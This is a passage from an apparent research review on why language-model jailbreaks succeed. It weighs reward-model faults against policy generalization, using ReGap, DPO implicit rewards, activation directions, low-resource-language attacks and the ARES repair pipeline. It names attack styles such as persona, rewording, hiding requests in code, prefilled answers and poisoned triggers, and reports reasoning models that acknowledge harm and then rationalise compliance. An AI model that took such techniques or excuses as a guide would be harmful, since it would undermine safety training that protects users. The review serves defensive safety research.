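ReGap is evidently a good predictor of whether a jailbreak will work. It is much weaker evidence of why the jailbreak works, because it is calculated only from the probabilities of two language models, without any scores from a reward model. On a harmful request, the reference model often already favours compliance, so a negative ReGap shows little more than that the policy now prefers the harmful answer.

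Suppose a reward model scores refusal 2 points above compliance and $\beta$ is 0.25. Perfect training would produce a ReGap of 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8. But if training never covered a certain disguise and refusal training didn't carry over to it, the policy behaves like the reference model on prompts that use it, and ReGap is 0 even though the reward model still scores refusal 2 points higher. Xie and colleagues treat any value close to or below zero as a sign of misspecification, so they would blame the reward for a failure that lies only in policy generalization. They found values around zero for attacked prompts, which is roughly what one would expect if safety training had failed to carry over.

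The trigger experiment cannot separate the two explanations either. Xie and colleagues got both answers to each prompt from the poisoned policy, the harmful one with the trigger and the safe one without it. The policy was therefore almost bound to favour the harmful answer when the trigger appeared. The reward was at fault in this case, since the triggers were planted through corrupted comparisons. But an attacker could also plant a trigger by training a model to imitate harmful answers, with no reward model involved, and ReGap would probably be just as negative. A better test would include jailbreaks that the reward model is known to score correctly.

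The AUROC result has a similar weakness. Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrases from a list of typical refusals. Unlike target loss, ReGap takes into account how likely the policy is to refuse, so it has a built-in advantage at predicting whether refusal phrases will appear.

Vicuna is also an awkward choice for an argument about rewards, because its developers trained it to imitate ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, without a reward model or preference comparisons. Xie and colleagues can still calculate an implicit reward because they view all fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning. But "reward" then means the change fine-tuning made to the model's probabilities, so it is almost true by definition that jailbreaks come from a faulty reward.

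The reference model was also not always the one that training had started from. Xie and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the reference even for Mistral 7B Instruct, which a different company had built from its own base model. They also tried the much smaller TinyLlama as the reference when attacking Llama-2-7b-chat. Attacks based on ReGap still worked on 10.6% of prompts within ten tries, the same rate as with the larger reference, though none now worked on a single try. The attacks never worked without a reference model, so the reference matters for finding jailbreaks. But an unrelated model's probabilities cannot show which reward shaped the policy.

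The problem also arises outside language models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows everything a person would do and wants to infer the person's reward. They model the person as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, and prove that any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. The same behaviour could come from a perfect planner with a reward for exactly what the person does, or from a planner that ignores the reward. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because explanations like these are among the simplest.

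The implicit reward avoids this ambiguity by assuming that training always finds the best policy for the reward, so every fault in the policy counts as a fault in the reward. Developers can check that assumption because they know how they trained the model. Chen and colleagues measured low ranking accuracies, which show that the assumption is often badly wrong.

Behaviour can still reveal much about a reward. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs a reward function by comparing a model's answers after RLHF with a baseline model's answers. The researchers tested the method in three settings where policies exploit flaws in their reward, including one that produces excessive refusals. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher, and policies trained on them performed about as well as the originals. In these settings the policy had learned what its reward favoured, but a jailbroken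 policy may not have. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) also reports recovering rewards that approximate the originals, but lists ambiguity as a key challenge. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

### Jailbreaks with a positive ReGap

The results for Llama-2-7b-chat fit the policy explanation better. Its ReGap stayed positive on every test prompt, even with attack text added, yet the attacks worked on 4.8% of the 104 prompts with one try and 10.6% within ten. Xie and colleagues interpret the positive values as robustness, and the model resisted far better than Vicuna 7B, where attacks worked on 98% of prompts within ten tries. But a negative implicit reward cannot explain the attacks that succeeded. They look like jailbreak B in the table, where training made compliance less likely but not by enough to prevent it. Llama-2-7b-chat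 is also the only one of the four models in the main comparison whose developer reports training it with a separate reward model.

These are only a handful of cases, and some may not be real exceptions. An answer can avoid the listed refusal phrases without being harmful. Xie and colleagues also calculated ReGap for a prepared harmful answer rather than for the answer the model gave, which might have had a negative value.

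### When there is no separate reward model

A good reply to the charge of circularity is that a model trained with DPO has no reward other than its implicit one. If that reward ranks a harmful answer above a refusal, the reward is wrong.

A negative ReGap could have any of three causes. The preference data may have had wrong labels, it may have lacked pairs that set a refusal against compliance with this kind of request, or the model may have failed to generalize from correct and relevant pairs to the jailbreak. The boundary between a data fault and a generalization failure is not sharp, because no dataset covers every disguise and developers always rely on some generalization.

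Missing pairs can sharply reduce refusals even when every label is reasonable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had two chat models each generate two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. They labelled refusals as better than compliance and used DPO to train each model on its own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before this training and 33.4% afterwards. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals of held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

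The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the preferred one. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, but both can become less likely, which makes other answers more likely. In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

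Suppose a model gives refusal A 40% of the time, gives refusal B 40% of the time and complies the other 20%. DPO then trains it to prefer A to B, and the shares become 30%, 5% and 65%. The implicit reward is 1.8 higher for A than for B, as the label requires. But it is also 1.5 higher for compliance than for A, so ReGap is negative. Someone who saw only the negative ReGap might conclude that labellers had favoured compliance, although none of them did.

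When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of answer pairs that differed most in the model's internal representations, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Training on human-labelled answers from a wider range of models also prevented the drop.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that, even with unlimited, correctly labelled comparisons, DPO can reverse the true order of two answers if the model cannot represent the true reward. In the paper's example, three answers have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The model has only one parameter, and raising the probability of the middle answer always lowers that of the best. If most comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst, training raises the middle answer and pushes the best one below it. Real models have billions of parameters, and the proof assumes that the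 policy stays close to the reference model, so the example shows that such reversals are possible but not that they are common.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons would often make different mistakes. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared such explicit reward models with DPO's implicit rewards. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%. But the differences were modest, with the implicit reward losing 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

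Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Their explicit and implicit models started from the same language models, trained on the same comparisons with the same pairwise loss, and differed only in how they calculated the reward. The explicit model adds a layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a score, while the implicit model uses the log-probability formula.

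In a controlled experiment with four small language models, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. This is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned almost the reverse of the intended preference for the new wording.

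Razin and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests a reason. When training raises the explicit reward of one answer, it also tends to raise the rewards of answers with similar internal representations, which largely reflect meaning. Changes in the implicit reward depend more on the particular tokens in each answer. Training can therefore raise the implicit reward of one answer while lowering that of another that says the same thing in different words.

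They then trained both kinds of reward model on real preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs each kind ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
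| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models generalized better to changes in wording, but not to changes in subject. The implicit models trained on chat were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code. Which type is better therefore depends on how the test data differ from the training data.

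Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. They used a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly more often than the explicit models, yet never produced a correct route themselves. So a policy that serves as its own reward model can rank answers correctly and still fail to produce a correct one.

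None of these comparisons used jailbreaks. The rewording changed only the answers, whereas a jailbreak disguises the prompt. The results are probably most relevant to jailbreaks that also ask for the answer in an unusual form, such as another language.

To investigate a jailbroken DPO model, a developer could train an explicit reward model on the comparisons used to train it, then score the jailbreak output and a refusal. If the refusal scored higher, the data probably contained enough information to favor refusing, and the policy had failed to generalize from it. If the harmful answer scored higher, wrong labels or missing pairs would be more likely causes, although the explicit model could also have generalized badly.

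## Signs that a jailbroken model recognised the harm

Researchers can also look for the cause of a jailbreak inside the policy. To refuse a harmful request, a policy has to distinguish it from a harmless one, and that distinction then has to change what the policy writes. The first step fails if the policy processes a disguised request much as it would a harmless one. The second fails if the policy distinguishes the request correctly but complies anyway.

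Recognition here means that harmful and harmless requests produce measurably different internal activity in the model, or different replies when the model is asked whether they are harmful. The policy must also be able to use that difference, because a trained classifier may extract a faint signal from a network that has no effect on the network's answers.

### Directions for harmfulness and refusal

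As a language model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces activations, a long list of numbers for every token. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, describe the standard way to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. Researchers choose a layer and a token position, average the activations over many harmful prompts, subtract the average over many harmless ones, and scale the result to length one:

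$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^{\top} v$$

Here $\mu$ is an average, $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, and $s(x)$ is the prompt's score along the direction $v$. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 5) for harmless ones. Dividing their difference, (3, −4), by its length, 5, gives the direction $v$ = (0.6, −0.8). The harmful average then scores 1.6 and the harmless average −3.4. A new prompt with activation (3, 2) scores 0.2, which is closer to the harmful average.

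The direction found depends on the token position where the difference is computed. In a chat model, fixed markers follow the user's request and open the reply. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference at those markers in 2024. Removing the resulting direction from the activations stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues applied the same formula at the last token of the request itself and found a different direction. They compared the two positions on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The activations grouped mainly by harm at the end of the request and mainly by refusal just before the reply. Researchers therefore call the direction at the end of the request a harmfulness direction and the one just before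 the reply a refusal direction.

Chua and colleagues measured both directions on successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B, using three kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness, before the reply | Refusal, before the reply | During the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | High | Suppressed | Both high |
| Rewords the request to sound acceptable | Lower than for harmless prompts | High | Both high |
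| Hides the request in code | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Harmfulness moderate |

The persona attack is consistent with the model recognising the harm but not acting on it, and the code attack is consistent with the model failing to recognise the harm. The rewording attack fits neither explanation, because the refusal signal was high and the model still complied. The patterns also vary between models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the persona and rewording attacks each left both signals moderate to high before the reply.

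The last column suggests that the harm becomes easier to recognise once the policy starts writing it down. However, Chua and colleagues measured each attack at the token where the signal peaked, which makes some signal more likely to appear. They suggest that the refusal signal comes too late to change the course of the answer once the policy has started writing it.

They also tried to repair the break with a training method called HARC. Whenever a request is harmful, HARC pushes the model's activations along both directions, before and during the reply, and teaches the model to imitate written refusals. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same data with imitation alone.

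| Attack success | Original model | Imitation alone | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rewording | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Llama, code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama, average of four attacks | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen, rewording | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, code | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen, average of four attacks | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |

Training by imitation alone produced most of the average improvement, so HARC's success is weak evidence that a missing link between the two directions caused the jailbreaks. The link seems to help the model refuse more selectively. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the Llama model trained by imitation alone refused 23.9% of requests, while the HARC model refused 3.5%.

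Code attacks remained the hardest to fix. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens an existing harm signal, and these prompts produce almost none. If so, code attacks work on these two models mainly because the models don't recognise the harm. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut the success rate of code attacks from 68.8% to 24.2%, so that model may have had a stronger signal to begin with.

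### What the signals measure

The clearest case of a model recognising harm without refusing comes from an attack that supplies the opening words of the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so words added after the prompt cannot change the activations on the prompt. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), this attack cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A classifier trained on the activations gave a harm score of 0.975 to the prompts the model complied with, compared with 0.966 for prompts it refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless prompts.

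The first two scores are nearly equal because of how the attack was designed, so their similarity cannot show what happens when an attack alters the prompt. It does show that a strong harm signal is not enough to produce a refusal. The strength of the signal still made some difference. Under a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 prompts and complied with 29. When one refused prompt and one answered prompt were compared at random, the refused prompt had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer.

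Models often seem to recognise harm less strongly when an attack disguises the request. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks rank lower than unsuccessful ones on internal harmfulness scores. Some disguises may work because they make the request look less harmful to the model. Another possible explanation is that milder requests both score lower and get answers more easily.

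There is a further problem with interpreting these scores. A classifier that reads the activations may be detecting the harm in the request or the model's own plan to refuse, and on most prompts the two coincide. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, separate them by comparing models that disagree about which prompts to refuse. Take the prompts that only one of two models, A and B, refuses. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that a prompt A refused gets a higher score from A's activations than one A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Their statistic is

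$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both models carry the same signal about the request, a score that favours A's refusals must disfavour B's to the same extent. For example, if $\pi_{AB}$ were 0.7, $\pi_{BA}$ would be 0.3 and the statistic would be 0. If each model's score follows its own refusals, both values could be 0.7, and the statistic would be 0.4. As a benchmark, using the model's own probability of opening with a refusal as the score gave a statistic between 0.45 and 0.49.

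Across 15 open models, the harm signal at the end of the request was largely independent of each model's refusals, as Zhao and colleagues had argued. But it weakened when researchers reworded the requests, framed them persuasively or wrapped them in jailbreak-style text. On these prompts, a simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs ranked requests by harmfulness better than Zhao and colleagues' original detector did in every model. So the signal may reflect the wording of a request more than recognition of harm.

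The signal just before the reply did better. It caught 44% of harmful prompts when Mishra and colleagues allowed it as many false alarms as the model's own refusals produced, while the model refused 32%. The signal closely followed the model's own decision, although the gap may look like recognition that the model failed to act on. Part of the gap came from unusually worded refusals that the researchers' list of refusal phrases had missed. The signal can also reflect a near-refusal, which is useful for a monitor but isn't a separate judgment of harm that the model then disregarded.

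### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Translating a harmful request preserves its meaning, so it can help test whether a model still recognises the harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Yoruba. Qwen's rate fell the most, from 85.6% to 28.8%, and Gemma's fell the least, from 94.5% to 70.3%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they had not simply stopped following instructions.

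The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages alone and used it to score prompts in the other languages. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, and in most languages a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in other languages.

Suppose a model tends to refuse prompts that score above 3. In English, harmful prompts score about 5 and harmless ones about 1. In Yoruba, they score about 2.5 and −0.5. Harmful Yoruba prompts are still easy to tell apart from harmless ones, but they fall below the refusal threshold.

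To test whether the direction influences refusal, Aziz and colleagues removed it from the activations for prompts in high-resource languages. Refusals of harmful requests fell to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding the direction to low-resource prompts restored many refusals, but this required a larger amount than in high-resource languages, and the models still answered some prompts. The researchers then built a classifier to determine when to add or remove the direction, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. In the low-resource languages, the intervention increased the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5.

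This is good evidence that information about harm survives translation, but weaker evidence that the model recognises the harm and fails to act, because Aziz and colleagues measured activations at the final token of the prompt, where the signal may already reflect the model's tendency to refuse. If harmless requests gave a 1% chance of refusal and harmful ones a 30% chance, the score would separate them well even though the model usually complied with both.

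The harmless prompts were also easy to tell from the harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the comparison with prompts that were harder to tell apart. They trained classifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. The easy test paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts have similar wording. (The paper once describes the harmful half of XSTest as safe requests, apparently by mistake.) The table gives the chance that a classifier scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

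| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 99.7% |
| French | 100% | 99.3% |
| Hindi | 100% | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

The average drop was 0.3 points in English and 27.6 points in the three low-resource languages. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed a similar pattern. Poor translation does not seem to explain all of the drop, because Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation quality but drops of 20.8, 3.9 and 1.9 points. Another possible cause is that the model splits words in some low-resource languages into many more tokens. When Balani and Panda allowed for both factors, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, though nine languages are too few to separate the causes reliably.

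The hard test changed the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones, so less obvious harmful requests may explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda also did not measure refusals, so they cannot show that weaker separation makes models comply. The two studies are compatible if low-resource prompts keep a coarse signal of harm but lose the finer distinctions. A coarse signal might be enough to refuse the blatant requests Aziz and colleagues used, but a model that relied on it more would also refuse many legitimate requests that only sound harmful.

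Even a clear sign that the policy recognised the harm would not show that the reward was correct, since the reward model that Shen and colleagues trained performed close to chance in low-resource languages.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

Another way to test recognition is to have the model give an explicit judgment. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 80,000 examples of Answer-Then-Check, in which the model summarizes the answer it intends to give, checks the summary against safety rules, and then replies to the user. If the check flags a harmful draft and the model still gives a harmful answer, the model identified the harm but failed to act on it, whereas a check that passes a harmful draft is a failure of recognition.

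The researchers tested the model on 313 harmful requests, both plain and under three kinds of attack, and judged the results with Llama Guard 3. Both columns show shares of all prompts.

| | Harmful draft passed by the check | Unsafe final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.00% | 0.64% |
| Rewording by another model | 7.99% | 10.22% |
| Persuasion | 1.28% | 3.19% |
| Nested fiction | 0.32% | 0.64% |
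| Average | 2.40% | 3.67% |

Failed checks could account for most of the remaining unsafe answers, even though the low average suggests that the check is reliable. Under the rewording attack, 25 harmful drafts passed the check and 32 final answers were unsafe. If all 25 drafts led to unsafe answers, the model would have failed to recognise the harm in 25 of the 32 cases. The true number could be lower, because a model can pass a harmful draft and still write a safe answer.

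The miss rate would also be higher as a share of harmful drafts. A different evaluator gave the drafts for reworded requests an average harm score of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this means roughly 22% of those drafts were harmful, the check would have missed more than a third of them. Drafts for plain requests had a higher average score, 0.38, and the check missed none. So rewording a request seems to impair the model's judgment even when it can read its own draft.

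Llama Guard's errors affect these figures too. A harmful draft that both the model and Llama Guard classified as safe would not count as a missed draft. The paper also attributes some of the unsafe verdicts on plain requests to Llama Guard misclassifying clear refusals.

This model had extensive training in checking drafts, so its performance does not show how well an ordinary chat model would recognise harm. A later version was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe drafts as well as safe answers. Almost all of its drafts were safe, so the check had few unsafe ones to detect.

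### Reasoning models that talk themselves past the harm

Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes state that a request is harmful and then comply. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several such models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. They used Llama Guard to identify the unsafe answers and another language model to check whether the models had noted the risk in their reasoning. The models had done so in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, and DeepSeek-R1 had in 93.7% of its cases.

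Mao and colleagues then classified how the models went from noting the risk to complying. In 57% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning treated a warning or disclaimer as enough to justify answering. In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as having an innocent purpose, such as education. The remaining few percent involved confused logic, often about contradictory instructions in the prompt.

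The overall figure combines different kinds of cases. A model that adds a warning still treats the request as risky, but appears to have learned that a warning makes the answer acceptable. It could have learned this from labellers who preferred cautious answers to refusals, or by generalizing poorly from topics where a warning is enough. A model that reinterprets the request may no longer treat it as harmful when it answers.

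*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examined that second possibility in safety-trained models that had received further training in mathematics, coding or similar subjects. The rate of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from below 5% before this training to between 60% and 95% after it. The requests were plain, so these are not jailbreaks in the usual sense, but in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning contained the excuses that a jailbreak prompt would supply.

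The models could still classify the requests. When Yong and Bach asked whether each request was safe, the models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the models acknowledged the harm in their reasoning.

The researchers tested the effect of the excuses by measuring a harmfulness direction and a compliance direction in one model, s1.1-7B, across 102 cases that people had checked. After a sentence that excused the request, the harmfulness score fell by an average of 2.9 and the compliance score rose by 3.1. When the model instead generated a sentence without an excuse from the same point, the scores barely moved, with harmfulness changing by 0.1 and compliance by −0.2.

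Adding the harmfulness direction back after the excuse made the model refuse more often, and adding it more strongly increased refusals further. This suggests that the excuses help cause compliance by reducing the harm signal. In these cases the model recognised the harm at first, but less strongly by the time it answered.

However, the excuses alone were not enough to make the model comply. When Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the mathematics and science training, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, even though about 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. The extra examples had lowered its general tendency to comply.

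### What recognition implies about the reward

Evidence that the policy recognised the harm does not show how the reward model scored the answer. The reward model may have favoured an answer that the policy can identify as harmful. If so, a policy that recognises the harm and complies has learned what training rewarded.

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a deliberately wrong reward, in which a judge gave higher scores to answers that broke safety rules more seriously. Both models then complied with almost all harmful requests. Yet when asked about the same kind of request, they rated it as a violation that a safe assistant should refuse, much as the original models did.

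A second set of models learned to comply by imitating harmful answers, with no reward involved, and their judgments of harm collapsed. The models trained with the faulty reward could still recognise harm, so recognition does not prove that a model's reward was sound.

Kabir and Tiganj also told the models to reflect on safety before answering, to test whether they could act on their judgments. On a scale from 1 to 5, average harmfulness fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for the reinforcement-trained Qwen model, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the imitation-trained one. For Llama, it fell from 5.0 to 2.7 with reinforcement training and from 4.9 to 2.5 with imitation training. Of the imitation-trained models, only Qwen was largely unresponsive to reflection, although the paper describes them all that way.

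These experiments show that a faulty reward can leave a model's recognition of harm intact. They cannot show how often faulty rewards cause ordinary jailbreaks, because they changed the models' weights and a jailbreak prompt does not. The models that Yong and Bach tested show that a model can also recognise harm and still comply without such a reward. Some had been further trained only to imitate worked solutions, and others had been trained by reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics, which did not directly reward harmful answers.

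A lack of recognition is also hard to interpret. If a request hidden in code produces almost no harm signal, the policy may comply because it never identified the request. If the reward model still scores the finished answer below a refusal, the jailbreak is a policy generalization failure, even though the policy never recognised the harm.

Recognition could still be weak evidence of a policy failure. Suppose policy failures and reward failures are equally common, and researchers find recognition in 60% of policy failures and 40% of reward failures. Finding it in a particular jailbreak would then raise the probability of a policy failure from 50% to 60%. No published study seems to have measured the actual rates. To estimate them, a developer would have to test for recognition in jailbreaks whose reward gap is already known.

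## Repairing one component at a time as a test of cause

Reward scores and internal signals describe a policy after training, so they can only suggest why it complies. A developer can learn more by changing one part of the system, holding the rest fixed and checking which jailbreaks stop working. If a jailbreak stops working after the developer trains the policy on new prompts with the old reward model, the reward model was good enough to train the refusal. If it stops working only after the developer corrects the reward model, a blind spot probably mattered.

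Engineers have used this approach on other systems with several trained components. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) applies it to a program that captions images by detecting what is in the picture, generating captions and ranking them. Crowdworkers corrected the output of one step, and the remaining steps ran on the corrected version. If the final caption improved, the corrected step had been part of the problem. But the components depended on one another, and fixing one did not always improve the caption. *SETA* (2026) warns that blaming the first component to fail in such a chain can mislead, and measures how closely each component's failures track those of the whole system.

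The test takes more compute for a chat model. The reward model influences the policy only through training, so correcting it has no effect until the developer retrains the policy.

### How ARES finds and repairs failures

The closest published example is ARES, in which Liang and colleagues repair both the policy and the reward model, and also report what happens when they retrain only the policy. Their policy is Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba, and their reward model is a 4-billion-parameter model from Skywork. A third model, the Safety Mentor, combines a topic, persona, goal and persuasive tactic into a disguised harmful request, and writes one harmful and one safe answer to it.

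Each attack then tests both models. A judge rates the policy's own answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful), while the reward model scores the mentor's two answers. Failures fall into three types.

| Type | Policy | Reward model | What the repair changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blind spot without a jailbreak | Refuses | Scores the harmful answer too high | Reward model |
| B: policy generalization failure | Complies | Scores the harmful answer low | Policy |
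| C: joint failure | Complies | Scores the harmful answer too high | Both |

These labels are uncertain because the reward model might reject the mentor's harmful answer but approve of the policy's own. A joint failure would then count as Type B. Elsewhere, the paper describes Type C as approval of the policy's own answer, so it is unclear which answer decided the label.

Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first, because a faulty one could reward harmful answers when the policy trains on the new prompts. They fine-tune it on comparisons from Types A and C, mixed with general helpfulness data and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The policy then trains on the prompts from Types B and C, along with the same two kinds of ordinary data. It samples four answers to each prompt, and the repaired reward model scores them.

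To check the judge, three security researchers each labelled 100 random answers from the search. They agreed with the judge on every answer it rated safe and on 96% of those it rated unsafe. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed on 98% of the safe ratings and 97% of the unsafe ones. The task was easier than most jailbreak judging, because anything short of a full refusal counts as unsafe. The sample is also small, so if the judge had rated 40 of the 100 answers safe, up to about 7% of all the answers it rates safe could be harmful without the check revealing it.

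### What each repair achieved

Before the repairs, Liang and colleagues gave Qwen3 extra reinforcement learning for helpfulness. The table compares this starting policy with several versions trained further. The safety rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that the judge rated 0. StrongReject here means a set of requests released with the judge of the same name.

| Training added | Reward model | StrongReject safety rate | HarmBench safety rate | Harmless requests refused |
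|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 3,000 ARES prompts, policy only | Original | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 10,800 general safety comparisons | Repaired with the same data | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 4,000 ARES samples | Repaired | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Retraining the policy alone, with the original reward model, produced much of the improvement. It gained 15 points on StrongReject and 11 on HarmBench, compared with 18 and 20 for repairing both components. Retraining with prompts from three other attack generators, again with the original reward model, raised the safety rate to 0.87–0.92 on StrongReject and 0.81–0.83 on HarmBench. However, those versions refused more harmless requests, at rates of 0.13 to 0.19.

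The original reward model was accurate on many harmful requests, which may be why the policy could learn so much from it. It ranked 99% of pairs correctly on two sets of dangerous and offensive requests. Its main weakness was DoNotAnswer, where the repair raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 94.8%. Accuracy on harmless requests that sound harmful fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%.

The joint repair used more data than the policy-only version, but this does not explain its advantage on HarmBench, because joint repair reached 0.91 with only 2,000 samples while the policy-only version reached 0.86 with 3,000. If the test used all 400 HarmBench requests, the difference is about 20 answers, a little more than expected by chance. The remaining 3-point difference on StrongReject is too small to conclude much from.

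The choice of prompts mattered about as much as repairing the reward model. ARES normally adapts its search to favour the kinds of attack that have already worked. When Liang and colleagues sampled attacks uniformly instead, joint repair reached only 0.91 on StrongReject and 0.88 on HarmBench. The StrongReject result is worse than that of policy-only repair with adaptively chosen prompts.

Even the part of the gain that depended on repairing the reward model may not have come from removing blind spots. Fine-tuning can also widen a reward gap that was already positive, which pushes the policy harder towards refusal. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which failures each version fixed. If the labels are right, retraining only the policy should fix Type B failures and leave most Type C failures in place. Liang and colleagues report only averages, which could hide joint failures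 that got worse under the original reward model.

### Why ARES cannot settle the cause

The starting policy makes missing prompts look especially important. Liang and colleagues had further trained the released model only for helpfulness, so almost any set of harmful prompts would have filled a large gap in its training. A policy already trained on many jailbreaks might gain much less from new prompts.

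The reward model is also not the one Alibaba used to train Qwen3. Its scores can show which failures it would correct in further training, but not which ones a reward model caused in the original training.

The search, on the other hand, favoured joint failures. After each success, ARES multiplies the weight of the attack components that contributed to it by

$$1 + 0.2\cdot\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\cdot\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1\right)$$

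where $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's harm rating and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. If the policy gives an extremely harmful answer, the multiplier is 1.2 when the reward model's score is 0 and 1.4 when it is 40. After five such successes, the weights would have grown 2.5-fold and 5.4-fold, before a cap and rescaling. The resulting data probably contain more joint failures than a random collection of jailbreaks would, which makes repairing the reward model look more valuable.

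The benchmarks may also measure how the model handles plain harmful requests more than how it handles jailbreaks. HarmBench's requests are undisguised, and the paper does not mention adding attacks to them. The joint repair did reduce failures on disguised prompts, from a rate of 63.5% before the repair to 4.3% in a second search afterward. There is no matching figure for the policy-only version, so the most useful comparison, between the two repairs on disguised prompts, is missing.

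Finally, Liang and colleagues never repaired the reward model while keeping the old training prompts, so it is impossible to tell whether the better reward model would have helped by itself or only together with the new prompts.

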